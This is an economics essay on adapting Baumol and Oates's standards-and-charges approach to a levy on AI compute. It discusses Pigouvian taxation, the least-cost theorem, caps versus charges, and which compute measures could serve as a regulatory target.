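# Adjusting an AI levy until a target is met: standards and charges when the damage cannot be estimated

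## Pricing a harm whose cost is unknown

The standards-and-charges approach is a way to tax a harm whose cost is unknown. A public authority sets a target for something it can observe, such as the sulphur dioxide in a city's air. It charges every polluter the same price per unit of pollution and adjusts that price until the air meets the target. The Princeton economists Baumol and Oates worked out the method for smoke and dirty rivers in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971). A tax on artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Some people want one to slow the development of the most powerful systems, because they fear a catastrophe, but no one can reliably estimate the damage the tax should reflect.

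### Externalities and the Pigouvian tax

An externality is an effect of an activity on people who take no part in it, and market prices do not include it. The usual example is smoke. In *A History of Pricing Pollution*, Banzhaf (2020) quotes the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou on factory chimneys in large towns, whose smoke harms buildings and vegetables and leaves the neighbours with bills for washing, cleaning and extra artificial light. The factory's owner pays none of those bills, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay them. A Pigouvian tax corrects this by charging for each unit of smoke an amount equal to the marginal damage, which is the harm to others from one more unit.

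The tax should equal the damage that would remain after every change worth its cost had been made, not the damage being done now. Baumol and Oates give the example of a factory that now does 50 cents' worth of damage per unit of output. If it installed smoke-control devices and made every other worthwhile change, the damage would fall to 20 cents, so the correct tax is 20 cents. Under a 50-cent tax, the owner would keep cutting smoke as long as the next cut cost less than 50 cents, even after a cut spared the neighbours only 20 cents' worth of damage, and the last cuts would cost more than they were worth.

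So an authority that wants to set the Pigouvian rate has to know the damage in a situation that does not yet exist. Baumol and Oates thought even the present damage could not be estimated, because pollution came from too many activities and affected too many people, and some of its worst effects, such as illness and ugliness, had no obvious money value. They concluded that economists "do not know how to determine the dosages" that Pigou's cure requires.

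### The damage from a training run

Compute is the calculation that builds and runs AI systems. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The word can also mean the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used for the calculation, as it does in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A training run is the long computation that produces a new model. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI output, points out that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order of 2023 both use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability and risk. A levy on compute is a charge per unit, most conveniently expressed as a percentage of the untaxed price. A levy of 50 per cent raises a computing bill of 100 dollars to 150 dollars.

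*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the FLOP that each company uses among the things on which a government could charge a Pigouvian tax. The trouble starts with the rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars and that one training run makes it slightly more likely. The run's expected damage, and hence the tax on it, is

tax = increase in probability × loss.

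The tax is 100 million dollars if the run adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe, and 100 billion if it adds one in a thousand. A large developer could probably pay the first sum and continue, but the second would stop almost any project. The size of the loss is also assumed, and a tenfold uncertainty in it would widen the range of possible taxes from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold.

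Experience would narrow the range very slowly. If each run independently carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of completing a thousand such runs without one would be 99.9 per cent. If the risk were one in a thousand, the chance would still be 37 per cent. A clean record would therefore favour the lower figure only weakly, and a regulator could not responsibly drop the higher one because of it. Researchers can study the harm from air pollution by comparing death rates in dirty and clean towns, but they cannot make that comparison for an event that has not happened and might happen only once.

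AI also presents the factory's other difficulty, that damage today differs from damage at the optimum. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between customers, stronger models and safety research, which lowers the risk from everything that comes later. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75 per cent. It falls to 51 per cent if the developer moves compute from customers to safety work early. When the starting probability is 25 per cent, the same policy lowers it to 14 per cent. The harm from a training run therefore depends on how much safety work came before it, much as the harm from a chimney depends on the devices inside it. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built on risk judgments, not as estimates of probability, so they show how far marginal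 damage could move but cannot establish its level.

Faivre and Cen take much the same view of the evidence in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), a survey of AI's externalities. They explain why each of eight kinds of harm is hard to measure. For electricity and water, the main problem is separating AI's use from the rest of a data centre's, which better metering and reporting could make easier. For catastrophic risk from developing the most advanced models, they call capability, probability and expected harm "inherently speculative".

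Faivre and Cen suggest that a uniform proxy rate may serve as a second best, and that a government can deliberately set a tax below the likely damage and still collect revenue. For the risks of very large models, they consider taxes on excess profits, but grant that these do not price any particular harm at the margin. This advice is reasonable for a government that needs revenue, but it is little help to one that wants to reduce the activity, because officials could not tell whether a levy of 10 per cent was too low or one of 300 per cent too high.

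### The procedure of 1971

Baumol and Oates proposed that the authority set the charge to reach a result it wants, rather than derive it from the damage. Officials can then check the rate against that result.

The standards-and-charges approach begins with a standard for something measurable. For example, the standard might limit sulphur dioxide in a city's air to a certain percentage, or require noise in residential streets to stay below a certain number of decibels at least 99 per cent of the time. Evidence about health or fish informs the choice, but Baumol and Oates admit that the standards are still "somewhat arbitrary" because they reflect a decision-maker's judgement of the minimum that a reasonable quality of life requires.

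The authority then charges everyone on the same terms. In the paper's river example, each installation pays for every gallon of waste it discharges, at a rate set by a fixed schedule based on how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decomposes. Each firm, rather than an official, decides how much to cut by comparing the charge with its own cost of cutting, so the total reduction comes at the lowest cost. This result is known as the least-cost theorem.

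The authority then monitors the river. If the water is still too dirty, it raises the charge and checks again. Baumol and Oates expected officials to learn fairly soon how much each rate reduces pollution. They also allowed for the standard to change, since a town that reached its first target at unexpectedly little expense might well choose a stricter one.

Adapting to each rate change costs firms money. Baumol and Oates say the authority should at least warn them in advance that changes are likely, so that they can design flexible plants, although this flexibility also costs money. But governments already managed the economy this way. When prices rose too fast or unemployment passed an acceptable level, they adjusted credit, public spending and taxes and waited to see the effect, without first calculating the damage from one more point of inflation.

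For AI, the authority might set a limit or a growth path for some measure of compute, charge a levy, and adjust it as the compute figures come in. It could do this without settling whether a developer owes 100 million dollars or 100 billion for a training run.

### Two ways of adjusting a tax

The paper also discusses a different scheme of repeated adjustment, which readers can easily mistake for the one it proposes. In this scheme, the authority taxes the activity at its current marginal damage, lets firms respond, then measures the marginal damage again and resets the tax to match. It repeats these steps, and the tax and the marginal damage may eventually meet at the optimum.

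They need not meet. Baumol and Oates make the point without numbers, by reference to examples from the economist Ronald Coase, but their own factory can supply some if one adds an assumption that is not theirs: that marginal damage falls in a straight line as the tax rises. With no tax the damage is 50 cents, and with a tax of 20 it is 20. Each extra cent of tax thus takes 1.5 cents off the damage, which reaches zero at a tax of about 33 cents. Now let an official begin with today's figure and set the tax at 50. Smoke falls so far that the marginal damage disappears. At the next review the official finds no damage and abolishes the tax, whereupon the smoke comes back, and the 50 cents with it. The tax swings between 50 and nothing and never settles at 20. (Had each cent of tax taken less than a cent off the damage, the swings would have shrunk and the tax would have found its level.)

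Even when the process converges, every round requires a new estimate of marginal damage. Baumol and Oates doubted that officials could revise tax rates quickly and easily based on "a fairly esoteric marginal net damage calculation". With AI, each review would reopen the argument over whether the risk is one in a million or one in a thousand.

Adjusting towards a target takes much less information. Officials need the measured quantity, the target, and good reason to think that a higher charge reduces the quantity. Suppose the town's standard happens to allow exactly as much smoke as the factory would make under a tax of 20 cents. Officials who start at 50 cents find the air cleaner than the standard requires and lower the charge. At 10 cents they find the air too dirty and raise the charge. They can get close to 20 cents without learning that it is also the marginal damage. This process can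 overshoot too, if the steps are large or the measurements arrive late, but officials can correct that with a better rule for changing the rate, which doesn't require data that nobody has.

Officials must still choose the target without knowing how large the damage is, but they face that problem only once, or at long intervals, instead of every time they change the rate.

### Where the idea came from

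*Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta, 2020) describes the stand-off in the 1960s that produced the method. American policy makers relied on direct controls, which economists thought wasteful, but nobody knew how to calculate the Pigouvian taxes that economists recommended instead. Allen Kneese, an economist at the research organisation Resources for the Future, had proposed charges on waste water in 1964, and he extended the work in 1968 with an engineer, Blair Bower. They drew on cases such as the Ruhr in Germany and the Delaware estuary in the United States, where it appeared that charges could reach a given standard of water quality at about half the cost of direct controls. Baumol and Oates acknowledged that others had come close to their idea, but they contributed the formal proof.

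Historians disagree about whether this approach descends from Pigou. Berta places Baumol and Oates firmly in Pigou's tradition. Banzhaf finds that environmental economists hardly cited Pigou before about 1970, called their proposals "effluent charges", and owed more to American work on land and natural resources. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Banzhaf is writing mostly about Kneese's generation of specialists, while Baumol and Oates came from public economics and said explicitly that they wanted to keep to the spirit of Pigou.

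John Dales, an economist at the University of Toronto, shared their doubts about measuring damage, but in 1968 he proposed that the government set the total amount of pollution, issue rights to that amount and let firms trade them. According to Berta, Dales knew that a charge could also reach a standard at low cost, but dismissed it as a "trial-and-error procedure" that would need costly corrections. David Montgomery, who proved in 1972 that tradable permits also reach a standard at least cost, thought repeated tax changes cumbersome and politically unattractive. Berta objects that both men assumed that a market finds its price at no cost, which biased the comparison in favor of permits. The objection is fair with regard to administrative expense, but a charge would still require trial and error. This matters more where the harm is irreversible, because pollution can stay above the target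 while the authority searches for the right rate.

Both camps were willing to give up the best level of pollution and settle for reaching a politically chosen level cheaply, and Berta's title refers to this willingness. In a 1972 passage that Berta quotes, Baumol acknowledged that the approach does not remove the difficulty of finding a true optimum but "sweeps those difficulties under the rug". He added that failing to act for the sake of perfection might bring greater regret.

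### Taxes on AI in 2026

By June 2026, proposals to tax AI computing power were "proliferating", according to Ostertag (2026), who opposes them in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. Virginia's lawmakers had by then approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. In Congress, Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax data centres' gross receipts to fund support for workers and communities was still only a proposal in September, when Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute criticised it.

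Two works come close to the adjustable charge that Baumol and Oates had in mind. In *Data Taxation*, Sammet and Wale propose a tax on training to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. An authority would adjust the rate continuously so that further advances remain "sufficiently taxed", but Sammet and Wale do not name a measurable quantity that would show when the rate was sufficient. Faivre and Cen also conclude that any AI tax would need repeated adjustment, but they do not specify what the adjustments should achieve either.

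## Deciding whether the method fits AI risk

The main economic argument for a uniform, adjustable charge is the least-cost theorem. Baumol and Oates proved it for firms that discharge waste, so it applies to a levy on AI compute only as far as AI developers resemble those firms.

### The least-cost theorem

According to the theorem, a uniform charge per unit achieves a given total reduction at the lowest cost. A simplified proof begins with a planner who knows every firm's costs. Firm i cuts its discharge by aᵢ units at a cost of Cᵢ(aᵢ), and each further unit costs more to cut than the last. To reach a total cut of A at the lowest cost, the planner must give every firm the same marginal cost, which is the cost of cutting one more unit. If marginal cost were 10 at a paper mill and 4 at a brewery, the planner could save about 6 by having the brewery cut one more unit and the mill one fewer.

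Now replace the planner with a charge of t per unit. A firm that would otherwise discharge eᵢ units faces a total bill of

Cᵢ(aᵢ) + t × (eᵢ − aᵢ).

The firm saves money by cutting as long as the next unit costs less than t to cut, so it stops when its marginal cost equals t. All firms face the same t, so their marginal costs end up equal, as the planner wanted. The authority has to find only one number, the t at which the cuts add up to A.

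Suppose two firms, X and Y, each discharge 100 units. If a is the number of units a firm cuts, X's marginal cost is a and its total cost is a²/2, while Y's marginal cost is 10a and its total cost is 5a². The authority wants to halve the total discharge from 200 units to 100. It can order each firm to cut 50 units, or charge both firms about 91 per unit, which would lead X to cut about 91 units and Y about 9.

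| | X cuts | Cost to X | Y cuts | Cost to Y | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 50 | 1,250 | 50 | 12,500 | 13,750 |
| Charge of about 91 | 90.9 | 4,132 | 9.1 | 413 | 4,545 |

The charge reaches the same total at a third of the cost. The firms also pay the authority about 9,091 for the 100 units they still discharge, but this payment is a transfer that uses up no resources. X is worse off than under equal cuts and would probably object.

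Real savings depend on how much costs differ between firms. If X and Y had identical costs, equal cuts would be the cheapest solution. Kneese and Bower estimated that charges would cost about half as much as direct controls in the only case for which Baumol and Oates had comparable figures. By 1992, when Cropper and Oates surveyed the field in *Environmental Economics*, many more studies had appeared, and their estimates of the cost of existing controls were often several times the minimum. These studies compared real regulations with a calculated ideal, so an actual charge would probably save less.

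The theorem holds even if firms pursue growth, sales or market share instead of profit, provided they produce whatever they choose to produce at the lowest cost they can. That helps with AI, where a developer may care more about being first than about this year's profit, but the theorem's other conditions are harder to meet.

### Total compute and the largest run

The theorem concerns a sum, so a unit that X cuts counts as much as one that Y cuts. Some proposals for AI would instead limit the largest single training run. The website Keep the Future Human, for example, argues for a hard cap on the computation that goes into any one neural network and says this would probably prevent runaway superintelligence.

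Cutting other training runs does not reduce the size of the largest one. Suppose the 100 units at X and at Y are now the sizes of their largest training runs, and the authority wants no run above 50. Each firm must cut 50 units, and the total cost of 13,750 is the lowest at which the limit can be met. A uniform charge would have to reach 500, the marginal cost of cutting Y's fiftieth unit, to bring Y down to the limit. At that rate X would abandon its run altogether, because it can cut even its hundredth unit for 100. The total cost would then rise to 17,500.

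A levy on total compute might also leave the largest run untouched. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of their research and development budgets three companies spent on the final training of released models. The share was about 10 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12 and 23 per cent at the smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. A developer that devotes 10 of every 100 units to its final run could halve its total, double the run to 20, and still have 30 units left for experiments. (The estimates measure money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat higher.)

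A government may still have good reason to restrain total compute, because developers use the rest of their research compute to discover better methods. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), the blogger felipecalerof considers limits on total research compute the closest thing to a brake on AI progress. The post adds a separate cap on single runs, partly to stop companies from using a whole year's allowance on one model. The least-cost theorem supports a charge for restraining total compute but not for capping single runs.

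### Few developers and large purchases

The proof assumes that each firm treats the charge and the prices of its inputs as fixed. This is reasonable for one of several hundred factories on a river, but frontier AI has only a handful of large developers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates their computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million.

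On these estimates, OpenAI has 28 per cent of the five developers' combined capacity. If a levy applied to those five and its rate depended on their total capacity, OpenAI's decisions would noticeably affect the rate it paid next, so it would have a reason to act strategically.

The largest developers also affect the price of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of a rise of about 30 per cent in the hourly price of AI chips during 2026. Anthropic alone spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. When a company this large buys less compute, it lowers the price of all the compute it still buys. It therefore holds back more than a small company would under the same levy, and its last unit of compute is worth more to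 it than a small company's last unit is to that company. The same total use of compute could be reached at lower cost if the large company used more of it and small companies used less.

I would expect this to reduce the saving rather than remove it.

At the end of 2025 the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so many other buyers also influenced its price. But the condition may become harder to meet. In a rough projection by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, increase their compute a third faster than the world as a whole, and hold about 80 per cent within five years.

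Market power in selling AI products raises a different problem. The theorem allows for monopolists, but a monopolist already produces too little, and James Buchanan showed in 1969 that a pollution tax could make society worse off by reducing its output further. Cropper and Oates report later calculations in which the gains from cleaner air or water typically far exceeded this loss. Those calculations are less reassuring for AI, because nobody can say how large the corresponding gain would be.

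### Unequal harm per unit

A charge on the total treats every unit as equally harmful. This is only roughly true of pollution, since waste does more damage at some points on a river than at others. Cropper and Oates note that uniform programmes can then forgo large savings. The differences may be far greater with compute. felipecalerof points out that a unit a frontier developer uses for new training methods carries different risks from one a start-up uses for a routine product.

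In the two-firm example, suppose Y is the frontier developer and each of its units is ten times as dangerous as one of X's. Before the levy, the weighted danger is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100. The uniform charge of about 91 halves total compute, but most of the reduction comes from X, so the danger falls by only a sixth, to about 918. The cheapest way to halve the danger is for each firm to cut 50 units, which requires a charge of 50 on X and 500 on Y. These are the same equal cuts that looked wasteful earlier, and they still cost 13,750.

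The example is deliberately awkward, but the pattern is plausible. The developers willing to pay most for compute may well be the ones doing the riskiest work. This is an exception to the usual argument for taxes, as felipecalerof concedes.

One remedy is to weight the units. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable compute permits with a multiplier that independent evaluators would raise or lower according to a developer's safeguards. Evaluators would have to judge whether one developer's compute was more dangerous than another's, but would not have to estimate what a catastrophe would cost. However, *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits for each source can be more efficient than tradable ones when the sources are imperfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between them reflects their expected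 harm. A simpler remedy is to apply the charge only to compute used for similar work, such as research at the largest developers.

### The test for using a standard at all

Baumol and Oates recommended their method for only some externalities. They called standards a blunt instrument, to be "used only sparingly", because a regulator that cannot estimate the damage, and so needs a standard, also cannot be sure of the standard's results.

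Their test uses a curve showing the benefit to society, minus the harm, at each level of the activity. A standard is justified if this curve falls steeply over most of the relevant range. Officials can then choose a somewhat arbitrary limit and still be fairly confident of an improvement. If the curve is almost flat, the gain may be smaller than the cost of running the scheme. If the curve rises over part of the range, the limit can leave society worse off.

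In practice, the method requires clear evidence of serious harm and a way to reduce the activity without huge cost. For pollution, Baumol and Oates could cite research on air quality and health, and evidence that firms had often managed to recycle waste water at surprisingly low cost.

The argument that AI meets the first requirement is that the most capable models pose the gravest dangers, and capability depends heavily on compute. felipecalerof makes this argument about misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and catastrophic misuse, but is unsure whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable. If the risk is anywhere near the levels in Gan's scenario, a small reduction in it would be very valuable.

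However, the evidence on AI differs in kind from the evidence on smoke. Baumol and Oates wanted clear reason to believe that the existing situation was imposing high social costs, whereas a catastrophe from AI lies in the future and, as Faivre and Cen emphasise, its likelihood is speculative. The link between compute and harm is also loose. "Compute is not harm", as Christoph puts it, and safety researchers need compute too. In the blog post *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien summarises a model in which competing developers divide the compute they buy between performance and safety, and concludes that simply changing the price of compute does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. A levy makes both uses more expensive, so its effect on risk depends on which one developers cut.

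The case for a levy therefore depends largely on whether delay is useful. *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* (Oates and Baumol, 1975) distinguishes harm that depends on current discharges from harm that builds up, as with mercury or the pesticide DDT. It favours prohibition for the second kind, because a lower rate of discharge only slows the accumulation. AI research builds up in a similar way, since a training method remains available once someone has discovered it. A government may still want to slow the accumulation if safety researchers and public institutions use the extra time to prepare, but otherwise the levy only postpones the danger.

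Critics have a strong argument that a broad levy would be costly. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, considers a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, which count lost output as waste. Ostertag expects it to slow the spread of AI in drug development, epidemiology, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and to discourage smaller firms most. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo makes a similar objection in a report by PYMNTS, and he and Ostertag warn that development would move abroad. The sums are also large, as Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of one trillion dollars in 2026, about 3 per cent of American GDP.

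Albrecht accepts that a tax would slow automation, but he counts only the drawbacks of slowing it. Someone who believes that frontier development endangers other people would accept some lost output to reduce the danger. Ostertag's examples are also less persuasive if the levy applies only to frontier research. Much AI compute is used outside the five largest developers, in fields such as biology and robotics, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used only about half of its own compute for research and training in 2025. A narrow levy could therefore leave most existing services untaxed. It would still delay any benefits of the next generation of models, and it would not stop developers from moving their research to another country.

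If a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars, as in the earlier illustration, a levy that deprived society of 100 billion dollars' worth of benefits would be worth having only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than one in a thousand. This is easier to judge than the exact size of a Pigouvian tax, because officials need to know only whether the reduction exceeds that threshold. But people who put the risk of a training run at one in a million will reach different answers from people who put it at one in a thousand.

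AI therefore does not meet the standard of evidence that Baumol and Oates set for harm, and it has a reasonable chance of meeting their standard for cost only if the levy is narrow. A government may decide to act anyway, since waiting for clear evidence of a catastrophe could mean waiting until it has happened. It would then be acting on its own judgement of the risk, and the method could only help it do so at low cost.

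### A charge or a cap

A government that has decided to limit compute could fix the quantity instead of charging a levy. With perfect information the choice would make no difference, because every quantity corresponds to some price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out what happens when an authority must announce either a price or a quantity before it knows what reductions will cost.

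His rule compares two slopes. Let c be the rate at which the marginal cost of reduction rises as firms cut more, and b the rate at which the marginal benefit falls. If σ² is the variance of the authority's error about marginal cost, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²).

A price is better than a quantity when c is greater than b, and worse when c is less than b. If uncertainty about the benefits is unrelated to uncertainty about the costs, it affects both instruments equally and drops out of the formula.

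Steepness in Weitzman's rule means how quickly the harm per unit changes from one unit to the next, while in Baumol and Oates's test it means how much harm each unit does. An activity that did a lot of harm per unit, but the same amount for every unit, would pass the test and also suit a charge.

Firms X and Y can illustrate the rule. The authority charges about 91, expecting the firms to cut 100 of their 200 units, but each unit costs 9 more to cut than it expected. The firms therefore cut only about 90 units and discharge 110. If every unit discharged does 91 worth of harm, this is the right response, because cutting another ten units would have cost more than the harm it prevented. A cap of 100 would have forced the firms to cut them anyway, wasting about 45. Suppose instead that a disaster follows whenever the total exceeds 105. The charge would then fail to prevent the disaster, while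 the cap would prevent it at a somewhat higher cost than expected.

A threshold therefore favours a cap. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the aircraft would be inefficient, because some could provide them more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few. If a price produces the wrong total, he regards producing it at low cost as secondary, which seriously qualifies the least-cost theorem. Baumol and Oates later recognised the problem. Their 1975 paper describes rivers in which a little more waste can use up all the dissolved oxygen, so that the cost of crossing the threshold is exceedingly high.

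felipecalerof applies the same reasoning to AI and assigns caps to misalignment and catastrophic misuse, where the harm may arrive suddenly, and taxes to unemployment and other social harms that grow more smoothly. The post also points out how hard it would be to find a tax rate that stopped training runs above, say, 10²⁷ FLOP without stopping many others.

That division is sensible if somebody knows roughly where the threshold lies, but the argument for it weakens if nobody does. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any total from 50 to 150 units. Each additional unit in that range then adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, so the expected harm per unit is constant and Weitzman's rule favours a charge. An authority that could narrow the range to between 100 and 110 would have good reason to hold the total below 100 with a cap. Better knowledge of the threshold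 therefore strengthens the case for a cap, but for AI that knowledge is still poor.

Steeply rising costs of reduction would also favour a levy. If developers could easily give up their least useful experiments but would suffer badly from losing the rest, a cap set slightly too low would be very expensive, whereas under a levy they could pay to continue. A levy also does better against separate quotas when many firms have costs that vary independently, because a single price leads the firms with the lowest costs to cut most. But there are few frontier developers, and they use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. Tradable permits would also share this advantage.

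The last consideration is how often the authority can change the rate. Weitzman acknowledges that his comparison would not matter if officials could adjust continuously and firms responded at once, since any error would disappear immediately. Baumol and Oates's approach depends on adjusting the rate, but an error still lasts until the next revision takes effect. AI developers can expand a great deal in that time. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 40 per cent growth every three months. At that pace, if a levy had no effect, a developer could have four times as much compute by the time an annual review corrected it. A quarterly review would limit the increase to about 40 per cent, which might still carry a developer past a threshold.

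## Choosing a measurable target

A river authority can measure water quality, but nobody can directly measure the danger from frontier AI. An authority that wants to slow it therefore has to pick a quantity that people already count or estimate, such as the compute in a training run or a score on a set of tests, and use that as a proxy for the risk.

### Five tests for a target

A usable target meets five conditions. Officials can measure it accurately enough to see the changes they care about, and they learn the figure soon enough to act on it. A lower figure goes with a lower risk. The figure falls when the levy rises, and developers cannot easily bring it down while carrying on as before.

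The accuracy officials need depends on how often they review the levy. Suppose compute is growing 5-fold a year and officials want it to grow only 2.5-fold. Over one quarter, it would grow 50 per cent at the faster rate and 26 per cent at the slower one, so the two paths would end up only 19 per cent apart. If the measured figure could be 30 per cent too high or too low, officials could not tell from one quarter's result which path developers were on.

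The tests conflict. Developers decide how much compute to buy, so their purchases should respond to its price, but compute is several steps away from any harm. Accidents and attacks are much closer to the harm, but they are few, come late, and have many causes besides the price of compute.

### Frontier training compute

Frontier training compute is the compute used in the largest single training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval 4-fold to 6-fold), which means it has doubled every 5.2 months.

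That interval is narrow because it describes a trend over several years. A single run is much harder to estimate. When a developer publishes little, researchers multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the run achieved and the length of the run. Denain and Wu assumed a share of 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training, which alone makes the estimate uncertain by more than a factor of two. They estimated that one undisclosed run, for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, probably cost between 5 and 51 million dollars.

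Compulsory reporting could remove most of this error, but the figure would still move in jumps because only a few runs set a record. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If such a record stood for a year, measured growth for that year would be zero, and the authority would lower the levy regardless of how developers had used the rest of their compute.

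Growth may also slow for reasons unrelated to a levy. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than nine months probably make no economic sense, a limit developers should reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, 5-fold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. An adjustment rule could still work, because it responds to the measured quantity whatever the cause. But officials who credited the levy with the slowdown would overestimate what the next increase in the levy could achieve.

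The weakest point of training compute as a target is its link to risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used about a fifth as much training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the researcher Anson Ho. Yet in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests, and Grok 4 scores 147. GPT-5 also used less training compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scores 138. OpenAI had used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training, according to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

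Developers could exploit this gap with methods such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT while using 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual count covers only the small model's training, so a developer facing a target for its largest run could meet it on paper by shifting work into generating data.

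### Total research compute

A target for all research compute would close that loophole, because moving work from a final run to an experiment or data generation does not change the total. It also suits a uniform charge, because the least-cost theorem is about totals.

Public data on research compute spending are poor. Denain and Wu had figures for three companies: OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax spent 216 million and 141 million over later twelve-month periods. The two Chinese companies published theirs only because they were selling shares in Hong Kong, and Epoch AI relies on press reports for data on Anthropic. More data are available on spending for all purposes, including serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, this spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

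Spending is a bad measure of compute, however. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, while the hourly price of renting chips rose in 2026. felipecalerof would count FLOP across all research activities, including failed runs, arguing that companies could more easily game a measure of spending or chip-hours. Developers already track their compute closely, so if the law required them to report it, an authority could have the figure within weeks of a quarter's end.

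A FLOP count also omits chips' memory and how fast they communicate, both of which matter when a model is running rather than learning. According to Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some research compute now goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. This work resembles ordinary use, so a target in FLOP would understate the growth of what developers can do with their chips.

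The most obvious way to cheat is to relabel research as service to customers. As a rough check, felipecalerof suggests subtracting customers' use from all the compute a company owns and comparing the remainder with the research compute it reports. Some uses would be hard for even honest companies to classify. Using a model to write training data is research, but using one to help the finance department probably isn't. The post proposes counting compute if the company controls it and its outputs benefit research in some way. Companies could also split into several legal entities, whose compute an authority would have to add together.

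The check is harder at a company that uses its chips for many other purposes. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is so wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its compute among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. This is a serious weakness, but an auditor with access to the records could reduce it.

### How efficiency erodes a compute target

Both targets count physical compute, and developers keep finding ways to do more with each unit. Effective compute allows for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a result now takes a tenth of the compute it took in the base year, each FLOP counts as ten. The yearly growth rates multiply in the same way:

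growth of effective compute = growth of physical compute × growth of efficiency.

If physical compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, for example, effective compute grows 15-fold. A levy that cuts physical growth to 2.5-fold then cuts effective growth to 7.5-fold. Because this growth compounds, the slowdown should be measured by the number of doublings (a logarithmic scale), not by the halving of the multiple. Effective compute goes from 3.9 doublings a year to 2.9, so progress is 26 per cent slower. Growth in physical compute alone slows by 43 per cent.

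In general, if g is the yearly growth of physical compute and a that of efficiency, with 0 marking the values before the levy and 1 the values after it,

slowdown = 1 − ln(g₁ × a₁) / ln(g₀ × a₀).

The formula can also account for the levy's effect on efficiency. More expensive compute gives developers a stronger reason to economise. If efficiency growth rises from 3-fold to 4-fold as a result, effective compute grows 10-fold and the slowdown is only 15 per cent. If it rises to 6-fold, there is no slowdown, although the authority's figures would still show physical compute exactly on target.

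Measured in time, the same results show only a short delay. A thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 2.6 years without the levy and 3.4 years with it, a delay of between ten and eleven months. If efficiency growth rises to 4-fold, the gain takes 3 years with the levy, and the delay falls to a little over five months.

### How fast efficiency is growing

The 3-fold figure is a common estimate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22-fold for models that anyone can download (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75). Researchers derived that figure from the falling price of a fixed score on a science test, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic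 progress (v2)* (2026).

Other estimates are far higher. Ho, at Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and adds that the answer might change from day to day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates 60-fold by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level. This figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

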